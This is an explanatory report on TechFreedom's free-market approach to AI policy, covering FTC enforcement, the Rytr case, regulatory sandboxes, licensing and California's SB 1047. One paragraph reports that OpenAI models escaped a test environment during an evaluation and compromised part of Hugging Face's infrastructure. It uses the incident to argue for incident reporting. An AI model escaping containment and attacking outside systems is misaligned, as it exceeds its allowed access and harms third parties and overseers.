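# TechFreedom's free-market approach to artificial intelligence policy

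## What is TechFreedom, and what did it believe before AI?

TechFreedom is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on technology law. Its staff argue that people should be free to build and sell new technology, and that government should step in mainly to remedy real harms. Berin Szóka, a telecommunications lawyer, founded it in 2010, according to Lawfare's *Berin Szóka*. It launched publicly in January 2011, which is probably why some profiles give that year instead. It has stayed small. InfluenceWatch's *TechFreedom*, which draws partly on tax filings, puts its revenue at about $531,000 in 2013 and $1.26 million in 2020. TechFreedom's *About* page lists nine people, including the board chairman.

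Those people mostly write legal arguments for officials and judges. When a federal agency proposes a rule or policy, outsiders can file written comments, and TechFreedom files many. It also testifies in Congress, organises coalition letters, runs a podcast and submits briefs in other people's lawsuits. The autumn of 2026 was typical. TechFreedom's *What We Do* lists comments on personalised pricing, a federal appeals court brief with twenty-one scholars of youth mental health and technology, and a letter defending broadcasters who report election polls.

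TechFreedom's work often concerns two agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency and also enforces antitrust law, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates communications networks. The work also often concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. An agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it.

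Szóka remains president but, according to Tech Policy Press' *Berin Szóka*, now follows internet law from Europe while writing a doctoral thesis in Dublin. Andy Jung is the AI policy counsel. James Dunstan, the senior counsel, wrote with Szóka and Jung on the limits of the FCC's power over AI, and Bilal Sayyed covers competition law. Corbin Barthold, who ran the group's appellate litigation and hosted the podcast, has left for NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies. By March 2025, TechFreedom had given Senate testimony on AI and elections, filed comments with the FCC, the federal standards body NIST and California's privacy agency, and published several newspaper columns, including one on the claim that AI is already regulated.

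### Funding

Donors provided all but about $500 of TechFreedom's revenue in 2020. InfluenceWatch names the Charles Koch Institute and the National Association of Broadcasters among its donors for 2019. Stand Together Trust, a philanthropy founded by Charles Koch, lists TechFreedom as a partner. Google's disclosures list it among the groups that receive "the most substantial contributions" from the company's policy team. TechFreedom also took part in Google's public policy fellowship, according to TechFreedom's *Recent Posts* (2023), and Stand Together Fellowships' *KIP Fall 2025* advertised a communications internship at TechFreedom.

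In June 2021, TechFreedom and twelve other groups urged the House Judiciary Committee to reject two antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms. Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks Asking Congress to Reconsider This* objected that the letter did not mention the signatories' funding from companies the bills would cover, though it acknowledged that one signatory, Americans for Prosperity, had no outright ties to those companies. Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Chorus of (Paid) Supporters* made a similar point about a thread of nearly four dozen tweets in which Szóka defended Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Neither the Gizmodo article nor InfluenceWatch's profile includes a reply from TechFreedom.

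The donors plainly have a stake in the outcome, but the published figures do not give Google's share of the budget or link any payment to a change of position. Szóka was already arguing in 2011 that people overrated the power of Google, Apple and Facebook. Their money may well explain why TechFreedom can employ staff to make that argument, but it does not show whether the argument is right.

TechFreedom's positions do not reliably follow party lines. By 2019 Szóka was calling Republicans his former natural allies, having split from them over their plans to rewrite Section 230. He often criticises Donald Trump. In March 2020 he stepped down temporarily to write a book, days after posting a tweet about Trump and COVID-19 that he deleted and apologised for.

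### Permission and precaution

Szóka set out the group's founding beliefs in *TechFreedom* (2011), a launch essay in the Washington Examiner. The essay argued against Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor whose book *Code* (1999) had warned that cyberspace, left to itself, would become a perfect tool of control. Szóka replied that people had feared IBM, Microsoft and AOL most just before a competitor disrupted their dominance, and that unpredictable technological change had displaced incumbents more effectively than any government attempt to steer it. He also argued that regulation slows innovation and invites capture by the regulated firms, because regulators must learn about new technology from them.

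He still thought government should promote and sometimes require corporate transparency, hold companies to their promises, support consumer education and better tools for users, and use antitrust law against true threats to consumers. He proposed that it use the least restrictive means of remedying "real harms". TechFreedom released its first book at the same launch, *The Next Digital Decade: Essays on the Future of the Internet*, in which 26 contributors with differing views addressed ten questions.

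The vocabulary comes largely from the writer Virginia Postrel. Her book *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) contrasted "dynamists", who trust open-ended trial and error, with people who want the future to follow a plan. TechFreedom still described its staff as dynamists when recruiting law students in its *2025 Legal Internship Program* (2025).

Much the same outlook is better known as permissionless innovation, the view that people should be free by default to try new technologies without asking a regulator first. Its leading advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, who like Szóka once worked at the Progress & Freedom Foundation. In *Making the Case for Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2015) offered the American internet as perhaps the best example, since people built on it without waiting for approval and some of what they built became household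 names. The rival view is the precautionary principle, that government should restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe enough. Thierer calls this the "mother, may I" approach. A post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog to which Szóka also contributed, likened precaution to treating inventors as guilty until proven innocent.

In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer made an exception to his position, allowing that there are "higher grounds" for some form of precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Read strictly, the exception requires all five conditions. It would not cover a technology with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a million people, because the harm is not highly probable, even though the expected toll is ten thousand lives. A defender of precaution will say the exception is too narrow,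 since trial and error is an unacceptable way to learn about a harm nobody can undo.

Thierer answers that precaution also harms people. He thinks it regulated nuclear power "out of existence", and that basing policy on hypothetical worst cases prevents many good outcomes. Both points seem partly right, so the main disagreement is over how probable a catastrophe must be before the burden of proof shifts, and Thierer doesn't give a number.

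The phrase "permissionless innovation" appears in neither TechFreedom's launch essay nor its mission statement, but both reflect the idea. In the mission statement, TechFreedom describes the future as a "never-ending process of trial-and-error" that it is in general for letting play out, and it calls for rules that focus on clear harms and leave people free to tinker. Neither text includes Thierer's exception. "In general" leaves room for one, and a duty to remedy real harms covers many cases. But a remedy comes after the harm, and neither text addresses harms too sudden or severe to remedy. The texts therefore don't show whether TechFreedom accepts or rejects Thierer's five conditions.

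The two defaults differ mainly in when the law acts. A city that requires taxi drivers to hold a licence before picking up a first passenger is using an ex ante rule, a legal duty that applies before any harm has happened. Under ex post enforcement, the city would let anyone drive and rely on regulators, prosecutors and injured passengers to pursue the drivers who cheat or crash. TechFreedom took a side in this debate in September 2013, when it applauded an FTC commissioner's attack on rules proposed by the District of Columbia's taxi commission, in a *Recent Posts* entry headed "Defend Uber!"

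Acting only after harm occurs means that nobody has to guess which newcomers will cause it, and honest newcomers lose no time. But this works only if someone can trace the harm to its cause and the wrongdoer can pay for it. A refund can make up for an overcharge but not for a passenger's death, which is why few cities let drivers work without some check beforehand.

### The law of the horse

Acting afterwards also requires a law to enforce. TechFreedom's answer relies on *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), an article by Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge. Easterbrook observed that courts decide many cases about horses, including disputes over sales, racing, kicks and veterinary care. He argued that a course collecting these cases would teach students very little, because sales fall under contract law and kicks under tort law, whether or not a horse is involved. Students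 would do better to learn the general rules and then apply them. He thought the same of computer networks, and added that legislators make mistakes often enough without trying to tailor statutes to a changing technology.

Lessig wrote the standard reply in 1999. He argued that cyberspace does teach something general, because software design can constrain people as effectively as a statute can, and a lawyer who knows only contract and tort may miss this. On that view, the horse is a poor comparison because software, unlike a horse, can be redesigned to change how its users behave.

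TechFreedom applied Easterbrook's argument to AI in comments to the White House science office. Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025) argued in *Request for Information* that "standard consumer protection problems" do not require a separate body of law for AI, just as they did not require one for horses. False advertising is one such problem, and an old rule handles it whether the product is a horse or a chatbot. The word "standard" matters because the analogy is much weaker for a harm that no general rule yet covers, and Easterbrook's article cannot establish how many such harms exist.

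### A flexible law and a watched agency

When TechFreedom refers to general law, it most often means Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress made the wording vague because it knew that any list of unfair practices would soon be out of date. It left the FTC to work out the details case by case, subject to court review.

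Szóka and Geoffrey Manne spent several years examining what had become of that arrangement. Manne heads the International Center for Law & Economics and was then also a TechFreedom senior fellow. In September 2013 the two wrote that the FTC had turned into the "Federal Technology Commission", and that December TechFreedom launched a project on reforming it. The project's first report complained that the agency had often tried to "untether itself from ordinary principles of jurisprudence". A longer report in May 2016 covered nine of the seventeen FTC bills then before a House subcommittee. Manne (2016) presented the report's argument to Congress in *Legislative Hearing on 17 FTC Bills*, and a U.S. Senate hearing record later reprinted the report alongside testimony by Szóka.

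Their history begins in the 1970s, when the FTC used its unfairness power to issue roughly one rule a month for fifteen months. It tried to ban advertising sugared cereal to children, and the *Washington Post* called it the "National Nanny". In 1980 Congress tightened the rulemaking procedure and let the agency's funding lapse, briefly closing it. That December the FTC issued a policy statement, a non-binding document explaining how it interprets its powers, and promised to weigh injury against benefit. Congress wrote the core of that test into law in 1994. The agency was cautious between 1980 and 2000, bringing just sixteen unfairness cases, all against plainly bad conduct.

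The internet then brought cases about data security, privacy and product design. Szóka and Manne objected less to the individual cases than to how they ended. An FTC investigation is expensive and embarrassing, so companies tend to settle by signing a consent order, in which they accept the agency's terms, typically for twenty years, without a court ruling on the law. Other companies read the order and adjust. Over time, these orders have formed a body of doctrine that no judge has tested, which some in the agency came to call a common law. Manne (2014), speaking for his own centre in *Humility, Institutional Constraints and Economic Rigor*, instead called it "a series of unadjudicated assertions".

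Julie Brill, then an FTC commissioner, said in 2013 that the agency's enforcement had established what some scholars call a common law of privacy, which she considered an achievement. Enforcement does give companies some guidance, but not a reasoned opinion explaining why one practice is lawful and a similar one is not. On this narrower point, Szóka and Manne have the stronger argument.

The report's remedies were mostly procedural. It recommended that FTC staff have to show that a violation was more likely than not before the agency issued a complaint, which might embolden a few more companies to go to court. It also called for economists to have a larger part in consumer protection cases and for Congress to review the agency every two years. Yet it described the FTC as "uniquely important and valuable", and proposed extending the agency's reach to telephone companies and other telecommunications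 carriers and making it easier to prosecute nonprofits that engage in for-profit activities. It even encouraged the FTC to try a new Section 5 rulemaking, the first in decades.

Szóka and Manne wanted to keep the FTC's broad standard and have courts, economists and Congress discipline the agency applying it, so they were not simply asking the FTC to do less. But these aims conflict, because enforcing the law after the fact, rather than requiring permission in advance, takes an agency that can act quickly and win. A higher burden of proof, more economic analysis and more litigation all slow it down. Szóka and Manne would say that a case tested in court guides everyone who comes later, while a settlement binds one company. That is true, but testing a case in court takes years, and consumers bear the harm in the meantime.

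TechFreedom has criticized the FCC at least as harshly, under both parties. TechFreedom's *National Broadband Research Agenda* (2016), filed in the last months of the Obama administration, accused the agency of manipulating broadband data to suit a predetermined regulatory agenda. In November 2026, TechFreedom led a coalition letter telling Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman under Trump, that his threats against broadcasters over their reporting on election polls were baseless.

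## Why does TechFreedom say existing law can handle AI?

In April 2024 Andy Jung wrote a column for the *Orange County Register* headlined "'Unregulated AI' is a myth". A year later, *Comments of TechFreedom* (Jung, 2025) said the column described how the law already governs AI, "especially in California". In March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, one of TechFreedom's main requests was that it say "up-front" that AI is already regulated. TechFreedom wanted the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies to enforce existing law against AI practices that hurt consumers, and it wanted the government not to write new rules for AI.

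TechFreedom said only that existing laws address "most" policy concerns about AI. In 2025 comments, Jung accepted that Congress might pass a new privacy law, so long as it targets concrete harms and displaces state rules on AI. In October 2025, in the comments that compared AI to Easterbrook's horses, Dunstan and colleagues agreed with the White House that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver AI's benefits.

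Using California as proof that the law already covers AI is a little awkward, because Jung also cites the state as a reason for Congress to step in. The comments criticize eighteen AI laws that took effect there in January 2025. Presumably the proof rests on California's general statutes rather than the AI-specific ones.

TechFreedom's filings rely mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act. They also cite a 2023 joint statement on bias in automated systems from the FTC, the Justice Department and the federal agencies for consumer finance and equal employment. Allied writers supply much of the remaining argument. *Freedom First*, from the Advocates, another libertarian group, applies employment discrimination law to discriminatory hiring tools, fraud law to AI scams, and defamation law to defamatory deepfakes. CircleID's *Rethinking AI Regulation* adds product liability, which holds a manufacturer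 liable for a self-driving car that malfunctions. The Cato Institute notes that many industries now using AI were already heavily regulated. In Technology Liberation Front's *Is AI Really an Unregulated Wild West?* (2023), Thierer also counted the courts among the existing means of handling AI, though he allowed that lawmakers might later need to fill gaps.

Hardly anyone disputes that these laws apply to AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Joe Biden, said in 2024 that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". People disagree about what the laws forbid for a particular AI product, and about whether anyone will enforce them.

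### Unfairness and deception

Section 5 bans unfair practices and deceptive ones. Under a test Congress wrote into law in 1994, whether a practice is unfair depends on the injury it causes, whether consumers can reasonably avoid that injury, and whether benefits outweigh it. Under the simpler test for deception, which the FTC set out in a 1983 policy statement, a company deceives if it says, omits or does something material that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. "Material" means, roughly, that it could affect what the consumer decides. The FTC does not have to weigh benefits in deception cases, because a misleading claim about a product has few significant ones.

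Most of the deception cases that Dunstan and colleagues describe are easy. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC charged that the service could not do a lawyer's work. Evolv promised that its AI security scanner would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, which the FTC said was false. The technology hardly matters here, and a company making false claims about a health tonic could lose the same kind of case. These deception cases are the best evidence for TechFreedom's view that old law can handle new products.

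Unfairness is harder. In 2023 the FTC charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with using facial recognition in its stores without reasonable steps to protect customers from false matches. TechFreedom finds little guidance in the case, partly because the FTC's press release called the system artificial intelligence while the order never mentions AI. This objection seems weak, particularly from TechFreedom. If the law needs no special category for AI, an order about facial recognition has no reason to use the term. A retailer could also learn from the case to plan for customers whom the system wrongly flags.

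### The Rytr case

TechFreedom regards only one unfairness case as directly about AI, the FTC's case against Rytr. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could produce 43 kinds of text, including customer reviews from April 2021. A user chose a tone and typed a few keywords, and the assistant generated a review. The FTC's *Complaint* describes a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. In September 2024, the FTC's majority charged Rytr with breaking Section 5 and announced a settlement. The two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented.

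The majority's evidence of injury was the number of reviews. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000, and one produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. The majority reasoned that fake reviews on this scale would lead shoppers to waste money and take sales from honest businesses. Holyoak (2024) replied in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted even one of these reviews, and that unfairness requires "proof—not speculation—of harm".

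Both sides have a point. The statute covers likely as well as actual injury, and it is hard to think of an honest reason to write 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used". But the FTC had the text of the drafts and could presumably have searched to see whether any had been published.

The majority argued that consumers could not avoid the injury because the reviews looked too authentic to tell from real ones. Neither dissenter contested this.

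The majority handled the benefits least well. It alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use and that unlimited false reviews did not benefit the public, which assumes that the reviews were false. Holyoak pointed out that a drafting tool saves time and may lead people to write honest reviews they otherwise wouldn't have written. She argued that even a wrong draft can help, because a dog owner who reads that the shampoo reduced shedding may remember that it increased it, and say so. The majority did not weigh these benefits, and its order banned Rytr from offering any review-writing service. A cap on the number of reviews would probably have stopped the handbag seller without affecting the dog owner.

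The second charge was that Rytr had given other people the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traced this theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold retailers clothing falsely labelled as wool. He argued that the theory traditionally covers two kinds of supplier: those whose product is inherently deceptive or useful only for breaking the law, and those who give others misleading marketing material to repeat. A tool with both honest and dishonest uses fits neither category, so its maker should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. Otherwise, he wrote, the FTC could go after the makers of pencils and word processors. Ferguson was willing to support AI cases. He backed the DoNotPay settlement announced the same day, and said he might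 have backed the Rytr complaint if the evidence had shown that the tool had no real legitimate use.

The dissenters' view later prevailed, after Ferguson became chairman under Trump and the AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, he and Mark Meador voted to set the Rytr order aside. They were then the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* noted that this was the FTC's first action under the plan. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners held that the complaint did not describe a violation. They accepted that a supplier who knows of a customer's fraud can be liable, but found no allegation that Rytr knew what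 its users did with the drafts.

The FTC still pursues fake reviews and has written to companies about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes the letters as a sign that the agency would now target the people who publish fakes rather than the AI tools used to write them. That approach fits TechFreedom's principles well because it punishes the wrongdoer and spares everyone else who uses the software.

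Pursuing people who post fake reviews may also be much harder than pursuing the company that supplies the tool, because the agency has to find them one at a time. One Rytr subscriber alone had generated hundreds of reviews for garage door companies from Beverly Hills to Grand Rapids. Consumer Reports (2024) urged the FTC to approve its settlement with Rytr because misleading reviews were the likely use of the service and the injury was foreseeable. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that the success of dishonest practices depends heavily on how effective enforcement is.

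### Law made by settlement

TechFreedom had criticised the Rytr case two months before the reversal, mainly for how little it resolved. Rytr had agreed to the order without admitting or denying anything, which Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong* called a "pragmatic solution to avoid litigation". According to Dunstan and colleagues, every other company in the FTC's consumer protection cases about AI also settled, so no court has ruled on the doctrines behind those cases. Many AI products can write a convincing fake review, and their makers cannot tell from the Rytr settlement what would make one of these products illegal.

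This is Szóka and Manne's older complaint about consent orders, and the Rytr case illustrates it far more vividly. Within about a year, the FTC banned a product feature and then lifted the ban, under the same statute and on the same alleged facts. The main change was who held the votes. A company that dropped a similar feature after reading the first order would have lost business to obey a rule that, according to the FTC, never existed.

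Other guidance is scattered. TechFreedom counted more than two hundred items tagged "artificial intelligence" on the FTC's website. It also complained that the Trump administration had deleted several Biden-era blog posts on the subject without explanation, including two that described how the ban on deception applies to AI.

TechFreedom wants the FTC to revive closing letters, in which the agency explains why it decided not to bring a case, so that companies can learn what is lawful as well as what is not. The FTC would also hold separate public workshops on unfairness and deception. One topic would be how to avoid unduly penalising open-source AI, whose developers release it for others to run and modify and so have less control over misuse. The agency would then publish a draft policy statement for comment, with concrete examples tied to past cases. It would also say which past actions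 had burdened innovation too much and what it had done about them.

These requests are sensible and would take the FTC little effort. The decision to set aside the Rytr order already serves part of the purpose of a closing letter, because it gives six pages of reasons why the company broke no law. But TechFreedom also hopes a policy statement would keep enforcement consistent across administrations, which seems optimistic. Its model is the FTC's 1980 unfairness statement, which drew on decided cases and rules. An AI statement would have to draw mostly on settlements, so it would restate positions that no judge has tested. It would not bind the FTC, and a later commission could withdraw it. The 1980 statement probably lasted in part because Congress wrote its core into law. A commission could also use guidance to stretch its powers, a risk relevant to the FTC's 2026 statement on AI accuracy.

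Dunstan and colleagues describe the policy statement as a second-best substitute for court decisions, which is about right. A developer could learn from it what the current commission thinks, but only the courts can decide whether the commission is correct.

### Asking to enter the sandbox

TechFreedom also proposes a federal regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme that temporarily waives some rules for approved firms. It counts fourteen states with sandboxes for particular industries, and Utah has one for AI. In TechFreedom's *On AI Regulation, FCC, FTC Must Stay Within Statutory Authority*, Jung argued that sandboxes let firms experiment while regulators gather real-world data.

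The model is the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. The bill would let anyone developing or using AI apply for a waiver or modification of a federal rule so they could test a product or offer it temporarily. Applicants would have to explain how the benefits outweigh the risks, including any risk of unfair or deceptive practices. Firms in the programme would report how many consumers they served and how they were addressing likely risks. The White House science office would oversee the programme with other agencies and tell Congress each year which rules it had waived and what benefits or harms had resulted.

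This fits poorly with a philosophy of not asking permission. A firm applies to a government office, argues that its product is worth the risk, and waits for an answer, which is close to what Thierer mocks as "mother, may I". It also favours firms that can afford to prepare a good application, and it gives officials a say in which companies escape a rule that still binds their competitors. Szóka warned of much the same kind of capture in his launch essay.

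The sandbox can reasonably be defended as a second-best measure, useful until Congress decides what to do. Companies that are free to launch have no reason to apply, so it matters only to those that an existing rule restricts. For a firm that already needs an agency's approval, a waiver may give it more freedom. TechFreedom also expects the data to help legislators improve the underlying rule for everybody.

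But the defence limits how much a sandbox can do. A sandbox helps with detailed rules in fields such as medicine or aviation, but much less with the broad standards TechFreedom prefers, since it may leave consumer protection law fully in force. Section 5 could therefore still apply inside the sandbox, with the uncertainty TechFreedom complains about. TechFreedom makes a similar point when it says that applicants would have to assess the risk of unfair or deceptive practices and cannot do that well until the FTC explains what those are.

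### Too thin, too slow or too weakly enforced

In October 2025, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) answered the same White House request to identify federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. In *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, EPIC rejected the idea that existing laws are a hindrance and called them a "necessary protection" for people whom AI affects. In a sense, EPIC was defending the same body of law that TechFreedom praises. Yet that July, in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, EPIC had described harms from "an unregulated AI industry".

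Those two positions can be reconciled, because a law can exist and still do little if it covers too few harms or if nobody enforces it. EPIC's second piece also objected to the instruction that the FTC revisit its Biden-era cases, an instruction that led to the Rytr reversal five months later. Whether existing law is enough depends on how agencies will enforce it, and that can change considerably when the commissioners change.

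Enforcing existing law after the fact can also be slow. Rytr began offering its review tool in April 2021, and the FTC brought its case almost three and a half years later, in September 2024. By then Rytr had already withdrawn the feature. If the majority was right about the harm, most of it had happened before the FTC acted, while on the dissenters' view the company then spent a year under an order it should never have faced. Either outcome weakens the case for acting after the fact, though a new AI statute would not necessarily have made the FTC move faster.

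Other critics think the problem is what general law covers. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) examine the case for regulating AI as a technology as well as in its particular uses. Fraud and discrimination law deal with one use at a time, after someone has been wronged. That works for a deceptive advertisement, but less well for a risk that arises from the model itself and could appear in many uses, and worst for severe or irreversible harm.

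TechFreedom's general argument about existing law does not address what may be the clearest gap in that law, which is how regulators learn about accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to European regulators, and notes assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. General law may well let a victim sue over the damage, but Section 5 contains no general duty to report an accident, and a regulator that acts only after harm must first learn of it. A narrow reporting duty would be a new ex ante rule, but it would be far lighter than a licence and would make after-the-fact enforcement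 work better.

*Law Proofing the Future*, by the legal scholar Dickinson (2026), is the best recent defence of relying on existing law. It describes a pattern, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson argues that the resulting statutes protect incumbents, discourage experiments and replace long-standing principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". This is a good reason to be wary of a statute written around today's chatbots. A general duty not to mislead customers can outlast many generations of products, as the DoNotPay case suggests.

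Old principles stay useful because courts keep applying them to new facts, but TechFreedom has mixed views of courts. It wants judges to test the FTC's theories. But when Jung argued for federal preemption in April 2025, he quoted a passage preferring "expert regulators" to "elected state judges, and lay juries", and he listed lawsuits by private citizens among the burdens on AI firms in California. He was discussing state AI laws, so he was not rejecting ordinary injury suits. Still, state judges and juries decide most of the negligence and product liability cases in which the common law adapts to new technology. Because the FTC's AI cases have been ending in settlements, judge-made law on AI is most likely to develop in those private suits.

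## Why does it oppose licences, a new AI agency and approval before release?

Courts hear a case only after somebody claims an injury, whereas a licensing office decides before a product reaches anyone. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for such an office. Brookings' *Licensing AI Is Not the Answer but It Contains the Answers* quotes his call for a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences and enforce safety standards. His written testimony was a little softer, suggesting "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing the most capable models, according to Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'*. A developer who must register only has to tell the government what it is doing, without waiting for approval as it would for a licence.

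TechFreedom has published little specifically about licences. It discussed neither the agency Altman proposed nor China in its 2024 comments to NIST or its writing that year against a California safety bill. Its opposition follows from its general preference for existing law over new AI rules, and the California bill imposed much lighter duties than a licence would.

TechFreedom's allies have made the case more fully. In the week of Altman's testimony, Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argued that licences would undermine innovation, burden competitors with compliance costs and help China catch up. A post that autumn on the Technology Liberation Front urged Congress to set aside "big new AI agencies or licensing schemes" and work on smaller gaps in the law. An essay in Law & Liberty called a licensing agency a "bureaucratic instantiation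 of the precautionary principle", arguing that nobody can know a model's properties before it exists and that ChatGPT's capabilities surprised even its creators. This is a good argument against requiring a licence before work begins, but a poor one against testing a finished model, because tests are meant to find unexpected capabilities.

### The cost of compliance and the largest firms

Regulatory capture means that regulation ends up benefiting the firms it should control, often the largest ones. Compliance costs can have much the same effect without any lobbying. For example, if a licence cost every applicant $2 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork, a firm earning $5 million a year would spend 40% of its revenue on it, while a firm earning $5 billion would spend 0.04%. The large firm might welcome the rule, since it would lose almost nothing and its small rivals may give up.

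Some groups that aren't libertarian share this worry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the Trump administration in 2025 that licensing schemes would entrench the biggest companies.

But the arithmetic holds only if the small firm has to pay. Altman proposed a threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further, arguing that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Under such a law, the $5 million firm in the example would pay nothing, and only its biggest competitors would bear the burden.

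Part of the capture argument still holds. Officials can lower a threshold later, and a growing firm may hesitate to cross it. Szóka's old worry, that regulators learn about technology from the firms they regulate, is also stronger when there are only a handful of them. And the companies can help write the rules. The day after the White House issued an order on frontier AI in June 2026, a leading developer published its own blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the blueprint as a plan to copy several state safety laws into federal law, block the states from adding more, and strengthen the federal centre that evaluates models. A developer can easily recommend duties it already meets. Those duties may still be good ones, so the source of a proposal is a reason to read it closely but little reason to reject it.

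OpenAI's record fits the moat theory only loosely. It asked for licences in 2023, but in 2024 it opposed the California bill, which would have applied to companies of its size and exempted most smaller ones. A self-interested company might do both, but in that case the theory explains support for regulation and opposition to it equally well.

### SB 1047 and open models

That California bill, SB 1047, prompted TechFreedom's most detailed argument about innovation. It would have applied to developers spending more than $100 million to train a model or more than $10 million to update one, according to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*. It would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", chiefly mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. These duties would have applied before any harm occurred, which makes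 the bill an ex ante rule even though it required no licence.

TechFreedom lists Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* (13 August 2024) among its own work. The article predicted a "death knell" for open-source AI. It objected mainly that the bill would make developers liable for "derivatives" of their models, including unmodified copies, versions retrained by other people, and copies combined with other software. It argued that this liability would lead developers to keep their models closed. It also objected to yearly outside audits from 2028, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and an annual certification under penalty of perjury.

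The worry about open models has a real basis, because any duty to control later misuse is harder for open developers to meet. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off an abusive user or withdraw the model, but a developer can do neither after publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This lack of control also makes an open release riskier, so it cannot settle whether the duty is fair.

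The article also overstated its case. It warned that the bill would handicap startups but never mentioned the $100 million threshold, which hardly any startup would reach. It said the bill demanded "superhuman foresight", though it also reported that the bill asked for reasonable safeguards. A better argument is that the bill could hurt startups indirectly. Many build on open models because they cannot afford to train their own, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains, so they would suffer if the largest developers stopped publishing theirs. Mozilla, which makes an open-source web browser, also worried that the $10 million category could catch small open-source developers.

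Two days after the article appeared, Senator Scott Wiener amended his bill. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* says he dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division, in effect a new state AI regulator, though a nine-member board remained. A press release quoted in *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047* says the amendments also replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones.

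On 27 August, TechFreedom and seven other groups signed a letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), which acknowledged the amendments but argued that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". The signatories objected that a state agency could revise which models the bill covered, using a test based on average cloud computing prices that would be hard to calculate. They also called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so whether it would have stopped open releases was never tested.

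TechFreedom's more lasting contribution is a test for when openness is too dangerous. In July 2024 the Commerce Department published two documents with conflicting approaches: draft NIST guidance on preventing misuse of AI models, and a report on open models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. The NTIA proposed weighing an open model's extra benefits against its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what closed models or other technologies already make possible. If a criminal can get the same instructions from a search engine, publishing a model that repeats them adds little danger.

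Jung (2024), in *NIST AI 800-1 Comments*, complained that NIST had ignored the marginal-risk test. In its draft, NIST told developers to publish weights only once they had adequately managed the risk of misuse, and it mentioned weighing the benefits of access only in a footnote on the last page. Some of its suggested safeguards, such as rolling a model back to an earlier version, are impossible once other people have copies. Jung asked for separate guidance on open and closed models. Jung (2024), in *NAIAC Public Meeting Comments*, repeated the request to a federal advisory committee. By March 2025, TechFreedom wanted every federal agency to apply the marginal-risk test to open models.

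The test rightly stops officials from blaming a model for harm that would have happened anyway, but its weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new open model were 3% more dangerous than the last, no single release would look alarming, yet twenty releases would raise the danger by about 80%. The NTIA also found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions permanently, which is different from finding the models safe.

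The test requires somebody to estimate the marginal risk. For open weights, that estimate is useful mainly before release, because nobody can take the model back afterwards. The test therefore does not fit well with a policy of waiting for harm, a problem TechFreedom does not dwell on. The test also implies that restricting a future model would be right if its extra danger clearly outweighed its benefits.

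### The race with China

Americans for Prosperity makes two claims in its warning about China, that rules slow American firms and that slower firms lose the race. TechFreedom's allies tend to treat them as one claim.

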